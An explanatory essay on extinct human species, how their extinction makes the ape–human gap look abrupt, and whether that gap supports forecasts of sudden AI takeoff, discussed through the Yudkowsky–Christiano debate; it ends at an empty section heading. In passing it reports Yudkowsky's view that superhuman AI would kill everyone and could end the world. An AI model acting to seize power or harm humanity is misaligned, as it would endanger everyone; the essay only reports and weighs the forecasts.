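# Extinct human species and the apparent gap between apes and humans

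## Apes, humans and the species that lived between them

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the nearest living relatives of modern humans. Chimpanzees fish for termites with stripped twigs and crack nuts with stones, while humans build spacecraft. For most of the last several million years, our ancestors shared the world with other upright-walking species, some of which made stone tools. All of those species are now extinct, and no living animal has abilities between those of chimpanzees and humans, so the difference looks like one great leap.

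The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, who wrote *The Gap* on what separates humans from other animals, examined the abilities usually proposed as uniquely human: language, foresight, reading other minds, intelligence, culture and morality. He found that great apes have some sophisticated capacities in these areas. He argues that the human versions differ because people have a drive to exchange thoughts and can imagine alternative situations and fit them into larger stories. He also argues that other species evolved such traits but died out. This claim is harder to support than the comparison with living apes, because researchers can't test extinct species such as Neanderthals. They have to infer what those species could do from bones, tools and, for a few species, DNA.

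Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) treat the difference between apes and humans as a precedent. They argue that a fairly modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that builds spacecraft, so a modest change to an AI system might produce a similar jump in ability. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical cases of technological change, defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the earlier trend would predict, and measures its size in years of earlier progress. If a quantity has been rising by one unit a year and then gains ten units at once, the discontinuity is about ten years. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, however long that takes. The precedent holds only if human evolution contained a jump. Comparing two living species cannot establish that, because it shows how large the difference is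 but not how long it took to arise.

### Cousins, not ancestors

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from a population of apes that split several million years ago, so humans did not evolve from chimpanzees. One line led to chimpanzees and bonobos, and the other led to us. A hominin is any species on the human side of that split, including our direct ancestors and the side branches that left no descendants. An intermediate species is an extinct hominin, not necessarily our ancestor, whose abilities on some stated measure lay between those of chimpanzees and modern humans.

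The last common ancestor was neither a chimpanzee nor a human. Chimpanzees have been evolving since the split for as long as we have, and how closely that ancestor resembled them is an open question. The American Museum of Natural History's *Studying Fossil Apes Key to Human Evolution Research* summarises a review by Sergio Almécija and colleagues, who describe two approaches to reconstructing it. "Top-down" researchers start from living apes, especially chimpanzees, and some of them assume the ancestor walked on its knuckles as chimpanzees do. "Bottom-up" researchers start from fossil apes, of which palaeontologists have documented more than 50 genera across Africa and Eurasia. The reviewers criticise both approaches, because living apes are specialised survivors of a much larger group, and people who work on a single fossil ape tend to interpret it to fit a story they already believe. Many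 of the fossils also combine features in ways that nobody expected of an early ape or an early human, and Almécija sees no consensus.

Measuring the gap between living chimpanzees and living humans leaves out their common ancestor, from which both evolved. The human line has changed more than the comparison suggests if that ancestor was worse than a chimpanzee at some task, and less if it was better.

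### When the lines parted

Geneticists date a split by counting the differences between two genomes, subtracting the variation already present in the ancestral population, and dividing the remainder by the combined rate at which the two lines accumulate mutations. This rate is hard to determine, so estimates vary. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put the split between humans and chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The American Museum of Natural History gives a range of 6.5 to 9.3 million, which does not overlap with theirs. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists several estimates, including 5 to 7 million, at least 7 to 8 million, and 10.6 million, the last from a study that extrapolated mutation rates from non-human apes.

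Fossils cast doubt on the youngest dates for the split. *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, from Chad, is about seven million years old, and *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* follows the general view that it is one of the earliest species on the human line. If so, a split 6.3 million years ago is too late. But that paper uses the fossil's age to set the speed of its molecular clock, so the clock cannot be used to check independently where the fossil belongs. Six or seven million years ago is a fair working figure, though the split may have happened a few million years earlier.

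Our split from the Neanderthals is far more recent. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia. Their closest relatives were the Denisovans, an Asian group that geneticists first identified from DNA found in a Siberian cave. Smithsonian Magazine gives the common view that modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans separated 500,000 to 700,000 years ago, and *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* gives nearly the same range, 510,000 to 707,000. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, uses an older range of 825,000 to 694,000 years ago for our split from the common ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans, and 585,000 to 504,000 years ago for the split between those two groups.

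These figures depend heavily on the model used to calculate them. *Estimating divergence times* also dated the Neanderthal–Denisovan split to around 970,000 years ago, which would make it older than the split of either group from us. The paper attributes this result to a history more complicated than its method assumes.

Interbreeding is part of the complication. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, found stretches of Denisovan DNA in two Neanderthals who lived in Siberia some 110,000 and 120,000 years ago. They also found signs that relatives of early modern humans had contributed DNA to the same Neanderthal line around 200,000 years ago. Reich proposes that Neanderthals formed when people of the modern human line spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago with a new stone-working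 technique, and interbred with the locals until about 95% of their descendants' ancestry was local. His evidence is a simulation, which he offers as proof that this could have happened, but it doesn't show that it did. Either way, a split date marks when two populations began to diverge, and they may have kept interbreeding for hundreds of thousands of years.

### The main hominins

The dates below are rounded and run from the oldest to the youngest generally accepted fossils or DNA. The first three rows use conventional dates, and further finds could extend any of these ranges.

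| Hominin | Years ago | Where | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* (several species) | 4.2–2 million | Eastern and southern Africa, Chad | Walked upright; brain not much larger than an ape's |
| *Paranthropus* (several species) | 2.7–1.2 million | Eastern and southern Africa | Side branch with massive jaws and molars |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.4 million | Eastern and southern Africa | Early member of our own genus |
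| *H. erectus* | 2 million–110,000 | Africa, Caucasus, China, Java | Longest-lasting species of *Homo* |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | Africa, Europe | Status in dispute |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | Europe, western Asia, southern Siberia | Interbred with us |
| Denisovans | Over 200,000–about 40,000 | Siberia, Tibetan Plateau, north-eastern China, Taiwan | Interbred with us |
| *H. floresiensis* | 700,000–50,000 | Flores, Indonesia | Very small; the "hobbit" |
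| *H. naledi* | 335,000–236,000 | South Africa | Small brain at a late date |
| *H. sapiens* | 300,000–today | Africa, then worldwide | The only survivor |

*Homo heidelbergensis* is the least secure name on the list. On the conventional account, which Davis sets out for London's Natural History Museum in *Origin of our own species pushed back by half a million years*, it was living in Africa and Europe by about 600,000 years ago and gave rise to both the Neanderthals and us. That is hard to reconcile with Reich's dates, which put the split between the two lines earlier. The museum reports that Chris Stringer, one of its palaeoanthropologists, uses the phrase "Muddle in the Middle" for human remains between a million and 300,000 years old. Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) added to the confusion in *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*. They predicted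 Denisovan anatomy from differences in gene regulation and looked for skulls that matched. One of their three best matches was Kabwe 1, a Zambian skull that many textbooks classify as *H. heidelbergensis*.

Any count of human species depends on which populations researchers classify as separate species. The Smithsonian Institution lists 21, according to Live Science's *How many early human species existed on Earth?*, and leaves out the Denisovans. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *The problem skulls from Yunxian*, would class both Neanderthals and Denisovans as *Homo sapiens*. Both sides accept that these populations existed.

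### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, scientists had the Denisovan genome but knew little about what Denisovans looked like. In 2021 researchers described a large, nearly complete skull from Harbin in north-eastern China as a new species, *Homo longi*, or "Dragon Man". The skull is at least 146,000 years old. Qiaomei Fu (2025) and her colleagues recovered 95 proteins from it, with variants closest to those of Denisovans. Fu also found mitochondrial DNA (the small part of the genome that passes from mother to child) in a chip of the skull's hardened dental plaque. Scientific American's *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like* reports that this DNA most resembled that of Siberian Denisovans from 187,000 to 217,000 years ago. Both the proteins and the DNA link the skull to Denisovans, so this identification looks solid.

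Most anthropologists had taken the skulls from Yunxian, in central China, for *H. erectus*. In September 2025 Xiaobo Feng and colleagues, including Stringer, published a digital reconstruction of one crushed skull, grouped it with Harbin, and built a family tree from it and many other fossils. On that tree, all the large-brained human groups of the last 800,000 years originated more than a million years ago, and the Neanderthal line branches off first, leaving the Denisovans as our closest relatives. Bower's *An ancient Chinese skull might change how we see our human roots* gives a date of 1.38 million years ago for the Neanderthal split.

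Hawks objects that this tree contradicts the genomes on both the order of branching and the dates. In the DNA, Neanderthals and Denisovans are each other's closest relatives, and their split from us is about half as old as the tree requires. He suggests that the Denisovans inherited some ancestry from older, *erectus*-like people in Asia, which could explain why their skulls look archaic even though most of their ancestry was recent. The DNA deserves more weight on the order of branching. A genome carries thousands of separately inherited stretches of ancestry, whereas two skulls can resemble each other because their owners faced similar conditions or kept the same ancestral features.

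In February 2026 a team that included Christopher Bae of the University of Hawaii dated the sediment around the skulls. Cosmic rays produce aluminium-26 and beryllium-10 in quartz near the surface. After burial the aluminium decays faster, so the ratio between the two gives the time underground. The team arrived at an age of 1.77 million years and calls the skulls *H. erectus*. The previous oldest estimate was 1.1 million years, according to the University of Hawaii (2026). Stringer told Live Science, in *Homo erectus skulls found in China are almost 1.8 million years old*, that such an age would not fit the rest of the fossil record. It would also make the skulls more than half a million years older than the Denisovan group to which his own model assigns them. A third skull from the site, which is reportedly less distorted and was not used in Feng's reconstruction, may help to settle which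 species they belong to.

### How recently we became the only one

Suddendorf notes that three genera of hominins, *Australopithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo*, were alive together around two million years ago. Larmer (2025), in *Inside the hunt for the other humans*, counts at least six other human species alive when *H. sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago.

About 100,000 years ago there were probably five or six human species, including our own. Neanderthals and Denisovans were both alive, and so was *H. floresiensis*, whose remains in one cave on Flores go back about 100,000 years. The fifth is *H. luzonensis*, another small species, from the Philippines. Its fossils are only about 67,000 years old, but *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* notes traces of hominins on the same island from some 709,000 years ago, which makes an earlier presence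 likely. The sixth, *H. erectus*, is doubtful. Its last well-dated fossils, from Ngandong on Java, are 117,000 to 108,000 years old, but a species usually outlives its last known fossils. *H. naledi* might have survived until then too, though nothing yet places it later than 236,000 years ago.

Most of these species lived far apart, and our ancestors may never have seen some of them, but they certainly met the Neanderthals. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* reports that modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years, and traces the Neanderthal DNA that all non-Africans share to interbreeding about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

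By around 40,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* was the only human species left, according to Scientific American's *Why Is Homo sapiens the Sole Surviving Member of the Human Family?* The true date could be somewhat later, because *Middle and Late Pleistocene Denisovan subsistence at Baishiya Karst Cave* describes a Denisovan rib from the Tibetan Plateau that is between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. If 40,000 years is right, *H. sapiens* has been the only human species for roughly an eighth of its existence, and for less than 1% of the time since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

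## How extinction can make a gap look abrupt

In the nineteenth century, opponents of evolution cited the gap between apes and humans as evidence against common descent. If people descended from an ape-like animal, there should have been creatures in between, and nobody had found any. Darwin answered in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that such gaps occur all over the animal kingdom. Orang-utans stand apart from their nearest relatives, tarsiers from lemurs, and the platypus from almost every other mammal. He argued that "these breaks depend merely on the number of related forms which have become extinct".

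### The argument from Darwin to Suddendorf

The biologist Richard Dawkins later illustrated this reply in *Gaps in the Mind* (1993). He imagines a woman on the coast of Somalia holding her mother's hand. The mother holds the grandmother's hand, and so on inland, with one yard for each person. After less than 300 miles, or about half a million generations, the line reaches a female ape who was the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. With her other hand she holds a second daughter, whose line of descendants runs back to the coast and ends in a living chimpanzee. Anyone who walked up one line and down the other would pass *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and perhaps an *Australopithecus*, but would never find a mother and daughter who differed more than mothers and daughters usually do.

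Dawkins compares humans and chimpanzees to a pair of gulls. In Britain the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull are clearly different species, but he says a chain of interbreeding populations around the North Pole connects them. Geneticists have since disputed whether these gulls form a true ring. Dawkins's broader point is that living intermediates once joined every pair of related species, but in most cases they have died out. He calls it "sheer luck" that none survive between humans and chimpanzees, and says that with different survivors the gap would be in a different place. He thought it arbitrary to base ethics on a boundary that a single surviving *Australopithecus* could upset.

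Suddendorf's *The Gap* applies the argument to our mental abilities. The book's short answer to why we appear so different, quoted in Newscana's *What separates us from other animals?* (2014), is that all closely related species have died out: "We are the last humans." In *Are we really different animals*, Suddendorf (2013) makes the more general point that "a gap is defined by both its sides". Chimpanzees became our nearest living relatives only when the last of the other human species disappeared.

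Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans and chimpanzees descend from one population of apes, through an unbroken series of parents and children who closely resembled each other.
2. Creatures at every stage between that population and modern humans therefore once lived, and some belonged to side branches that existed alongside our ancestors.
3. All of those species are extinct, while chimpanzees and modern humans survive.
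4. Anyone who compares only living species will find nothing between the two, whether our ancestors passed through the stages quickly or slowly.
5. So the empty space between living chimpanzees and living humans is not evidence that the human line changed abruptly.

None of the three writers draws this conclusion about speed, but it follows from what they say. Darwin was defending common descent, Dawkins was attacking a moral boundary, and Suddendorf was explaining why we seem unique. Gradual evolution followed by extinctions would leave a gap between living apes and humans, as would a sudden leap, so we can't tell from the gap which happened. Treating it as evidence of a leap is an example of survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only the cases that lasted.

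Darwin's version of the argument risks being circular. He noticed many gaps among the lemurs, a varied group, and inferred that they had "probably suffered much extinction". Someone who infers extinctions from gaps can't then use those extinctions to explain the gaps. Independent evidence has to come from fossils, and Darwin had little of it. He could cite a fossil monkey from Attica, in Greece, that connected two groups of living monkeys, but he conceded that no known species, living or extinct, bridged the gap between humans and apes. Palaeontologists have since discovered hominins that provide that evidence, so the argument is much stronger now.

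Darwin's passage also ranks human peoples. He predicted that "civilised races" would exterminate "savage" ones and that the great apes would also die out, widening the break between humans and apes. He placed the existing break between Africans or Aboriginal Australians and the gorilla, with Europeans further from the apes. This ranking is false, because all living people belong to one species and every human population has been separate from chimpanzees for the same length of time. Evolving Thoughts' *Myth 7* (2009) points out that Darwin's own theory of common descent implies that all peoples are equally evolved, and suggests that he failed to distinguish culture from biology. His argument about extinction does not depend on the ranking, because the missing intermediates are other species, such as *H. erectus*, not living peoples.

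### Three quantities that "the gap" can mean

People who talk about the gap between apes and humans may have any of three quantities in mind.

The gap among living species is the difference, on some stated measure, between modern humans and their nearest surviving relative, so it depends on which species survive. If chimpanzees and bonobos died out, our nearest relative would be the gorilla, whose line split from ours at least 10 million years ago, as Yoo and colleagues estimate. The gap would widen without humans becoming any cleverer. According to the University of Queensland's *Understanding humans' place in nature* (2013), Suddendorf thinks the gap may be growing mainly because people are killing off the remaining apes. Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* repeats his question about whether our grandchildren will think themselves even more extraordinary, with monkeys as their closest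 living relatives.

The rate along the lineage is how fast a trait changed over time in the line leading to modern humans. It doesn't depend on which species are alive today. If a population of Neanderthals still lived in the Pyrenees, the skulls of our ancestors would have the same sizes and dates. Measuring a rate requires dated fossils or tools from different periods, which comparisons between living animals can't replace.

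In a threshold effect, a small, continuous change in a cause produces a large change in its results. For example, if each person infected in an epidemic infects 0.9 others on average, one case leads to about 10 cases in total before the outbreak dies away. At 0.99 the total is about 100, and above 1 the outbreak can spread through a whole population. Something similar may have happened in human evolution if, for example, a modest improvement in learning from others allowed knowledge to build up faster than people lost it. Whether this happened does not depend on how many other human species are alive today.

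Extinction changes only the gap between living species. Forecasters who expect an AI system to jump in ability because humans did are assuming that human ability rose quickly or that it jumped after crossing a threshold. The absence of living intermediate species is not evidence for either assumption.

Forty thousand years ago, when other human species were still alive, the difference between *Homo sapiens* and its nearest living relative was certainly smaller than it is today. But *Homo sapiens* and chimpanzees both already existed, and they were biologically about as far apart as they are now. The Human Journey's *The Gap*, a review of Suddendorf's book, does not separate these two comparisons. It notes that other human species were alive then and concludes that the difference between humans and other animals "would have been very small".

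Living intermediates make the difference between two species look gradual without making it any smaller. Darwin illustrated this with two insects. A female scale insect fixes its mouthparts in a plant, sucks the sap and never moves again. Worker ants build nests, store seeds, keep aphids as people keep cows, and fight battles. He judged the mental difference between these insects to be greater than that between humans and the highest of the other mammals. Yet nobody regards it as a leap, because other living insects fall between the two.

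However, his example does not help us judge how fast the human line changed. The lines that led to ants and to scale insects separated hundreds of millions of years ago, whereas humans and chimpanzees have had six or seven million years to become as different as they are. The human line may therefore have changed unusually fast, and extinction is not evidence against that.

Darwin made the same point in the *Origin of Species*, where he wrote that extinction "has only separated groups: it has by no means made them". Darwin Online's comparison of the book's editions shows that he changed "separated" to "defined" in 1872 and left the rest of the claim unchanged. He then imagined every form that had ever lived reappearing at once. Nobody could draw boundaries between the groups, he argued, but a naturalist could still pick out typical members of each and give a general idea of how much they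 differed. If every hominin came back to life, the boundary between apes and humans would disappear in the same way, but a chimpanzee would still be unable to understand a complex sentence. Extinction explains why no living species falls between chimpanzees and humans, but not why the two are so different.

### Species scattered at random

A simple model gives an idea of how much extinction can do to the appearance of a gap. Take a single measure of ability and put chimpanzees at 0 and modern humans at 100. Then scatter n other species between them at random, with every position equally likely. They cut the range into n + 1 gaps. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, works out how large these gaps are on average. The typical gap is 1/(n + 1) of the range, and the expected size of the largest gap is

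(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)) / (n + 1).

With no species in between, the largest gap is the whole range. With one species, the larger of the two gaps can be anything from half the range to all of it, and averages 75%. With two species, there are three gaps, which average 11%, 28% and 61% of the range from smallest to largest.

The sum in the formula comes from an equivalent problem about waiting times. Random gaps have the same proportions as the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random, without ageing, after a year on average. With three bulbs burning, the first failure comes after a third of a year on average, the next after another half-year, and the last after a further full year. The longest-lived bulb therefore lasts about 1.83 years on average, and the three lifetimes together average three years. Dividing 1.83 by 3 gives 61%. (Dividing one average by the other is legitimate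 here because, for this kind of lifetime, a bulb's share of the total doesn't depend on how long the total is.)

The last column of the table uses another formula from the same paper, (n + 1)/2ⁿ, for the chance that some gap covers more than half the range.

| Species in between | Average gap | Expected largest gap | Chance that one gap covers over half the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
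| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 75% |
| 5 | 17% | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 27% | 1% |
| 20 | 5% | 17% | Under 0.01% |

Even randomly placed species leave a conspicuous gap somewhere. If ten species are placed at random between two others at the ends, the largest gap is expected to be about three times the average. A visitor who saw all twelve alive might well notice that gap and look for a special explanation, although it arose by chance.

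Every gap in the sequence has the same expected size, so the distance between humans and their nearest neighbour averages 1/(n + 1) of the range, the figure in the second column. If ten species lie in between and all of them die out, the expected distance from humans to their nearest surviving relative grows elevenfold, from 9% of the range to 100%, even though chimpanzees stay at 0 and humans at 100. The expected largest gap grows less than fourfold.

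About 100,000 years ago there were probably four or five other human species. If they had been scattered at random between chimpanzees and us, the largest gap between neighboring species would be expected to cover 46% of the range with four species, or 41% with five. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows where most of those species stood on any measure of ability. Brain volumes measured from fossil skulls can replace the random points in this calculation.

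### A living Neanderthal for comparison

Split times also give a rough estimate of how much the extinction of a particular species widened the gap. Our line separated from that of Neanderthals about 0.6 million years ago and from that of chimpanzees about 6.5 million years ago. If Neanderthals had survived, the gap among living species would be smaller, but how much smaller depends on how differences build up over time.

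If two lineages change at constant rates, the difference between them grows in proportion to the time since they split. Our lineage split from that of Neanderthals about 0.6 million years ago and from that of chimpanzees about 6.5 million years ago, so we should expect to differ from Neanderthals about a tenth as much as we differ from chimpanzees.

A trait might instead wander up and down at random, as if each step were decided by a coin toss, with heads a step up and tails a step down. The typical distance from the start is about 10 steps after 100 tosses and about 100 steps after 10,000. Because many steps cancel out, this distance grows with the square root of time, and so does the typical difference between two lines that both wander this way. The square root of 0.09 is 0.30, so the expected difference from a Neanderthal would be about 30% of the difference from a chimpanzee.

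Other dates change these results somewhat, but less than the choice between steady change and a random walk does. Combining Yoo and colleagues' younger date for the chimpanzee split with the older date Reich uses for the Neanderthal split gives 11% to 15% for steady change and 33% to 39% for a random walk.

On any of these figures, one surviving species would remove well over half of the present gap. The random-walk figure may be less suitable for human mental abilities, because a trait that rises over millions of years under natural selection doesn't change direction at random. But neither calculation allows for a lineage whose evolution speeds up, which is what people mean by a jump.

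### Extinction is not random

The spacing model starts with species at random positions and does not specify which of them die out. Darwin argued in *Origin of Species* that competition is generally fiercest between members of the same species, nearly as fierce between varieties, and next most severe between species of the same genus, since they come into the closest contact. He wrote that natural selection leads to "much extinction of the less improved and intermediate forms of life". If he was right, a successful species will tend to lose its nearest relatives first.

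In the model, the size of the gap next to humans depends heavily on which species die out. Suppose ten species are randomly placed between chimpanzees and humans, and five go extinct. If the extinctions are random, the survivors are still randomly placed, and the expected gap next to humans is one-sixth of the range, or 17%. If the five species nearest to humans die out instead, the expected gap is six-elevenths of the range, or 55%, which is more than three times as wide.

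Dawkins's "sheer luck" is probably too strong. Suddendorf thinks that our ancestors may have contributed to the extinctions, and a close competitor with a growing population could plausibly have caused at least some of them. To outcompete these species, our ancestors need not already have been far more able. Darwin wrote that "the slightest advantage" could decide the outcome between competing forms, and over hundreds of generations a population that leaves slightly more surviving children can displace another completely. The extinction of every close relative is compatible with a large mental advantage, a small one, or advantages that had little to do with intelligence.

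### Change need not be steady

Darwin wrote that naturalists were "quite ignorant" of how fast organisms could change under favourable conditions. He knew from domestic animals that some lines descended from a species may not change at all while others change greatly in the same period, and he thought this might have happened with humans. He also imagined three lines descending from a common stock, two of which changed so little that they remained in the same genus, while the third changed enough to be classed as a separate order.

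This undermines any attempt to infer abilities from split times. Suppose that 80% of the mental difference between chimpanzees and modern humans arose on our line after it split from the Neanderthal line. If the Neanderthal line had barely changed since then, a surviving Neanderthal would stand at about 20 on the scale from 0 to 100, and the gap between us and our nearest living relative would still be 80% of what it is now. If nearly all the change came before the split, that gap would almost vanish. The figures of 10% and 30% assume that no such burst occurred, so they are not evidence against one.

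Dawkins's unbroken line of mothers and daughters doesn't exclude a burst either. In his picture, half a million generations separate us from the common ancestor. Suppose the whole difference is 100 points, and 50 of them arose within 5,000 generations, or 1% of the time. The average change during this burst would be a hundredth of a point per generation, about a hundred times the rate in the other generations, but still too small for a mother to notice in her daughter. Evolution by small steps can therefore be very fast when measured over geological time.

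Intermediates must have existed, and their extinction makes the gap look emptier than it was. But this doesn't mean that our ancestors spent a long time at each stage. Some psychologists go further and hold that human minds differ from ape minds in kind. If they are right, a scale that treats every position between the two as equally attainable is misleading.

### One scale of ability may not exist

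A line from 0 to 100 assumes that a single number can place each species. Darwin wrote that a classification based on any one organ, even the brain, or on mental faculties alone, was almost certain to prove unsatisfactory. When naturalists tried to arrange wasps, bees and their relatives by habits and instincts, he said, the result was thoroughly artificial. He was concerned with ancestry, which many small resemblances reveal better than one large difference does. Abilities raise a related problem, because a species can be close to humans in one respect and close to chimpanzees in another. On some measures it may not lie between them at all. Neanderthal brains, for example, were at least as large as ours, according to Scientific American's review.

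Adding abilities to the model widens the gap considerably. The model can give each species an independent random position in each of the six areas that Suddendorf examined, from language to morality, and measure its distance from humans by its largest shortfall in any area. With ten species and one area, the nearest species falls short by 9% of the range on average. This rises to 27% with two areas, 41% with three, and 63% with all six. (For n species and d areas, the average is the product of dk/(dk + 1) for every whole number k from 1 to n.) Even with all ten species alive, humans might look rather isolated, because it is unlikely that any of them would be close to the human end in every area.

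Real abilities are surely not independent. An animal that can imagine future events will probably also plan better, and language would help with nearly everything on the list. The right figure for ten species therefore lies somewhere between 9% and 63%, but nobody knows where. This range means extinction may account for less of our apparent isolation than the one-line model suggests, especially if humans are unusual because they have several abilities together.

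The positions may not be spread evenly either. According to Scientific American, Suddendorf holds that many extinct hominins shared the two capacities he thinks most important, imagining alternative situations and linking minds together, and were therefore more like us than like apes. Suppose ten species fell at random in the half of the scale nearer humans. The gap next to humans would average less than 5% of the range, and the gap between chimpanzees and the least able of the ten would average about 55%. If all ten were alive, we would have close neighbours, but there would still be a wide gap between apes and the other hominins, rather than between them and us. Dawkins meant this when he said that the gap would be in a different place, and it is a reason to ask about *Australopithecus* as well as Neanderthals.

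### Fossils and the missing minds

Fossils can reveal extinct species that a comparison of living species leaves out, but the fossil record is also incomplete. When an animal dies, scavengers and decay usually destroy its body, and only a tiny fraction of skeletons end up in sediment that preserves them. Erosion then has to expose the bones, and somebody has to find them before they crumble. Darwin, following the geologist Charles Lyell, described the discovery of vertebrate fossils as "a very slow and fortuitous process". He added that geologists had not yet searched the regions most likely to hold remains connecting humans with an ape-like ancestor.

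Researchers have since found hominin fossils in many of those regions, but the coverage is uneven. In 1993 Dawkins had no names for the intermediates on the chimpanzee side of his chain because nobody had found their fossils, and fossils of the chimpanzee line remain extremely rare. Researchers can trace some of the changes on the human side but almost none on the chimpanzee side, so they can't say with any confidence how much of the present difference arose on each.

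Unlike extinction, incomplete preservation can distort the apparent rate of change along the lineage as well as the appearance of the gap. Suppose that a trait rose steadily from 0 to 100 over six million years and that palaeontologists have ten fossils with random dates. The formula for the largest gap applies to dates as well as abilities, so the longest stretch without a fossil will cover about 27% of the period on average, or roughly 1.6 million years. The skulls on either side of that stretch would differ by about 27 points, and they might look as if they came from before and after a sudden change. With a hundred fossils, the longest stretch shrinks to about 5% of the period.

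A sparse record can just as easily make a sudden change look gradual. If the trait stood still for most of those 1.6 million years and then gained its 27 points in 100,000, someone with only the two skulls would divide the change by the whole interval and get about a sixteenth of the true rate. Such a record can't show whether a change was abrupt or gradual, and more fossils from the poorly covered periods would help more than further analysis of the well-known ones.

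Dates of first appearance are biased in a more predictable direction. The oldest known fossil of a species is almost never its first member, so species usually look younger than they are. *H. luzonensis* may be an example. If its ancestors left the much older traces of hominins found on the same island, its lineage began more than 600,000 years before its oldest known bones.

Steady change can appear to accelerate when a species' oldest known fossil is younger than the species itself. Suppose the trait that rose steadily from 0 to 100 over six million years reached 50 in an intermediate species three million years ago. If the oldest known fossil of that species is only two million years old, the trait will appear to have gained 50 points in the first four million years and 50 in the last two. Its rate of change then appears to double, from 12.5 points per million years to 25, although it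 was 16.7 throughout.

Minds are harder still to trace, because thoughts and speech don't fossilize. A skull shows the size and rough shape of the brain, but little about what that brain could do. Stone tools last, but wood, hides and plant fibres usually rot. Archaeologists can detect an ability only if someone used it to make something durable in a place that preserved it. If people could plan or speak for 200,000 years before leaving such evidence, the ability will seem to have begun suddenly and late. Archaeologists may also underestimate a species that worked mostly in wood, placing it too close to apes and exaggerating how much our own line changed afterwards. Researchers make the opposite mistake when they take an accidental scratch for a symbol.

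## The chimpanzee–human comparison as evidence about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who believes that superhuman AI would kill everyone, often cites chimpanzees and humans as evidence that AI's abilities could jump. His best-known opponent on this point is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming it. In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay in a chat room, and the two then debated there. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript.

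Christiano calls his view "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. A four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a period. He thinks growth could stay near its usual rate until an AI ends the world.

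### The argument step by step

The argument from apes to AI has five steps, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans and chimpanzees separated recently | The date of the split, which limits how long the change along the lineage can have taken |
| 2 | Their brains have much the same design | The anatomy of two living species |
| 3 | Their achievements differ enormously | The gap among living species |
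| 4 | So a small change in a mind can produce a huge gain | A fast rate along the lineage, or a threshold effect |
| 5 | So a small change in an AI system might do the same | A relevant likeness between evolution and AI development |

The species between chimpanzees and humans existed and died out, so their absence today doesn't show that evolution leapt from one to the other. This refutes the naive version of the argument, which relies on the third step alone.

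The full version of the argument doesn't depend on the absence of living intermediate species, because its first three claims would still be true if *Homo erectus* were alive today. Those claims also show that the change was fast by evolution's standards, since whatever changed on the human line after the split did so within six or seven million years, less than 0.2% of the history of life. But this is only an average rate, and the fourth step needs evidence of a burst or a threshold.

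### *Homo erectus* as "a slightly worse human"

Yudkowsky accepts that there were intermediate species. Christiano claimed in his essay that someone can always train a slightly worse AI before a really powerful one. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that evolution likewise produced *Homo erectus*, "a slightly worse human", before us.

He denies that the intermediates had intermediate effects. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. He also claims that evolution did not pass through creatures that generalized 95% as well as humans and had 10% of the impact. Generalizing here means handling problems unlike any one's ancestors faced. He says natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water-pouches and outwitting other humans, and the same brains could also do nuclear physics and metallurgy. Natural selection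 adds only a few genes at a time, so if this many new abilities arrived together, he argues, some small changes to a mind must bring very large gains.

In his examples from technology, too, each invention had precursors, but none of them did a large fraction of what the finished machine did. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it produced no useful power then. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

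The extinction argument still undermines some of his evidence. He asks why no nonhuman primate can learn to drive with only ten times a human's accident rate, but the obvious candidates, such as Neanderthals, are extinct. His question about why chimpanzees have no spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon has the same weakness.

The claim about a tenth of the impact is different because it concerns extinct species and archaeologists can partly check it. The result depends on what counts as impact. *H. erectus* spread from Africa to Java, so its territory was probably more than a tenth of ours. It built no power stations, but *H. sapiens* also had none for roughly its first 300,000 years, and 100,000 years ago our species' effect on the planet was far below a tenth of what it is today. Low impact therefore can't prove that a species lacked general intelligence, unless early *H. sapiens*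 lacked it too.

Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He says that building a nuclear plant also took "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". Elsewhere in the commentary, he gives writing and science as examples of innovations that may have crossed a threshold. But that means some of the gain came from accumulated knowledge, so the third step of the argument overstates what a small change in the brain achieved by itself.

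### A gradual cause and a threshold

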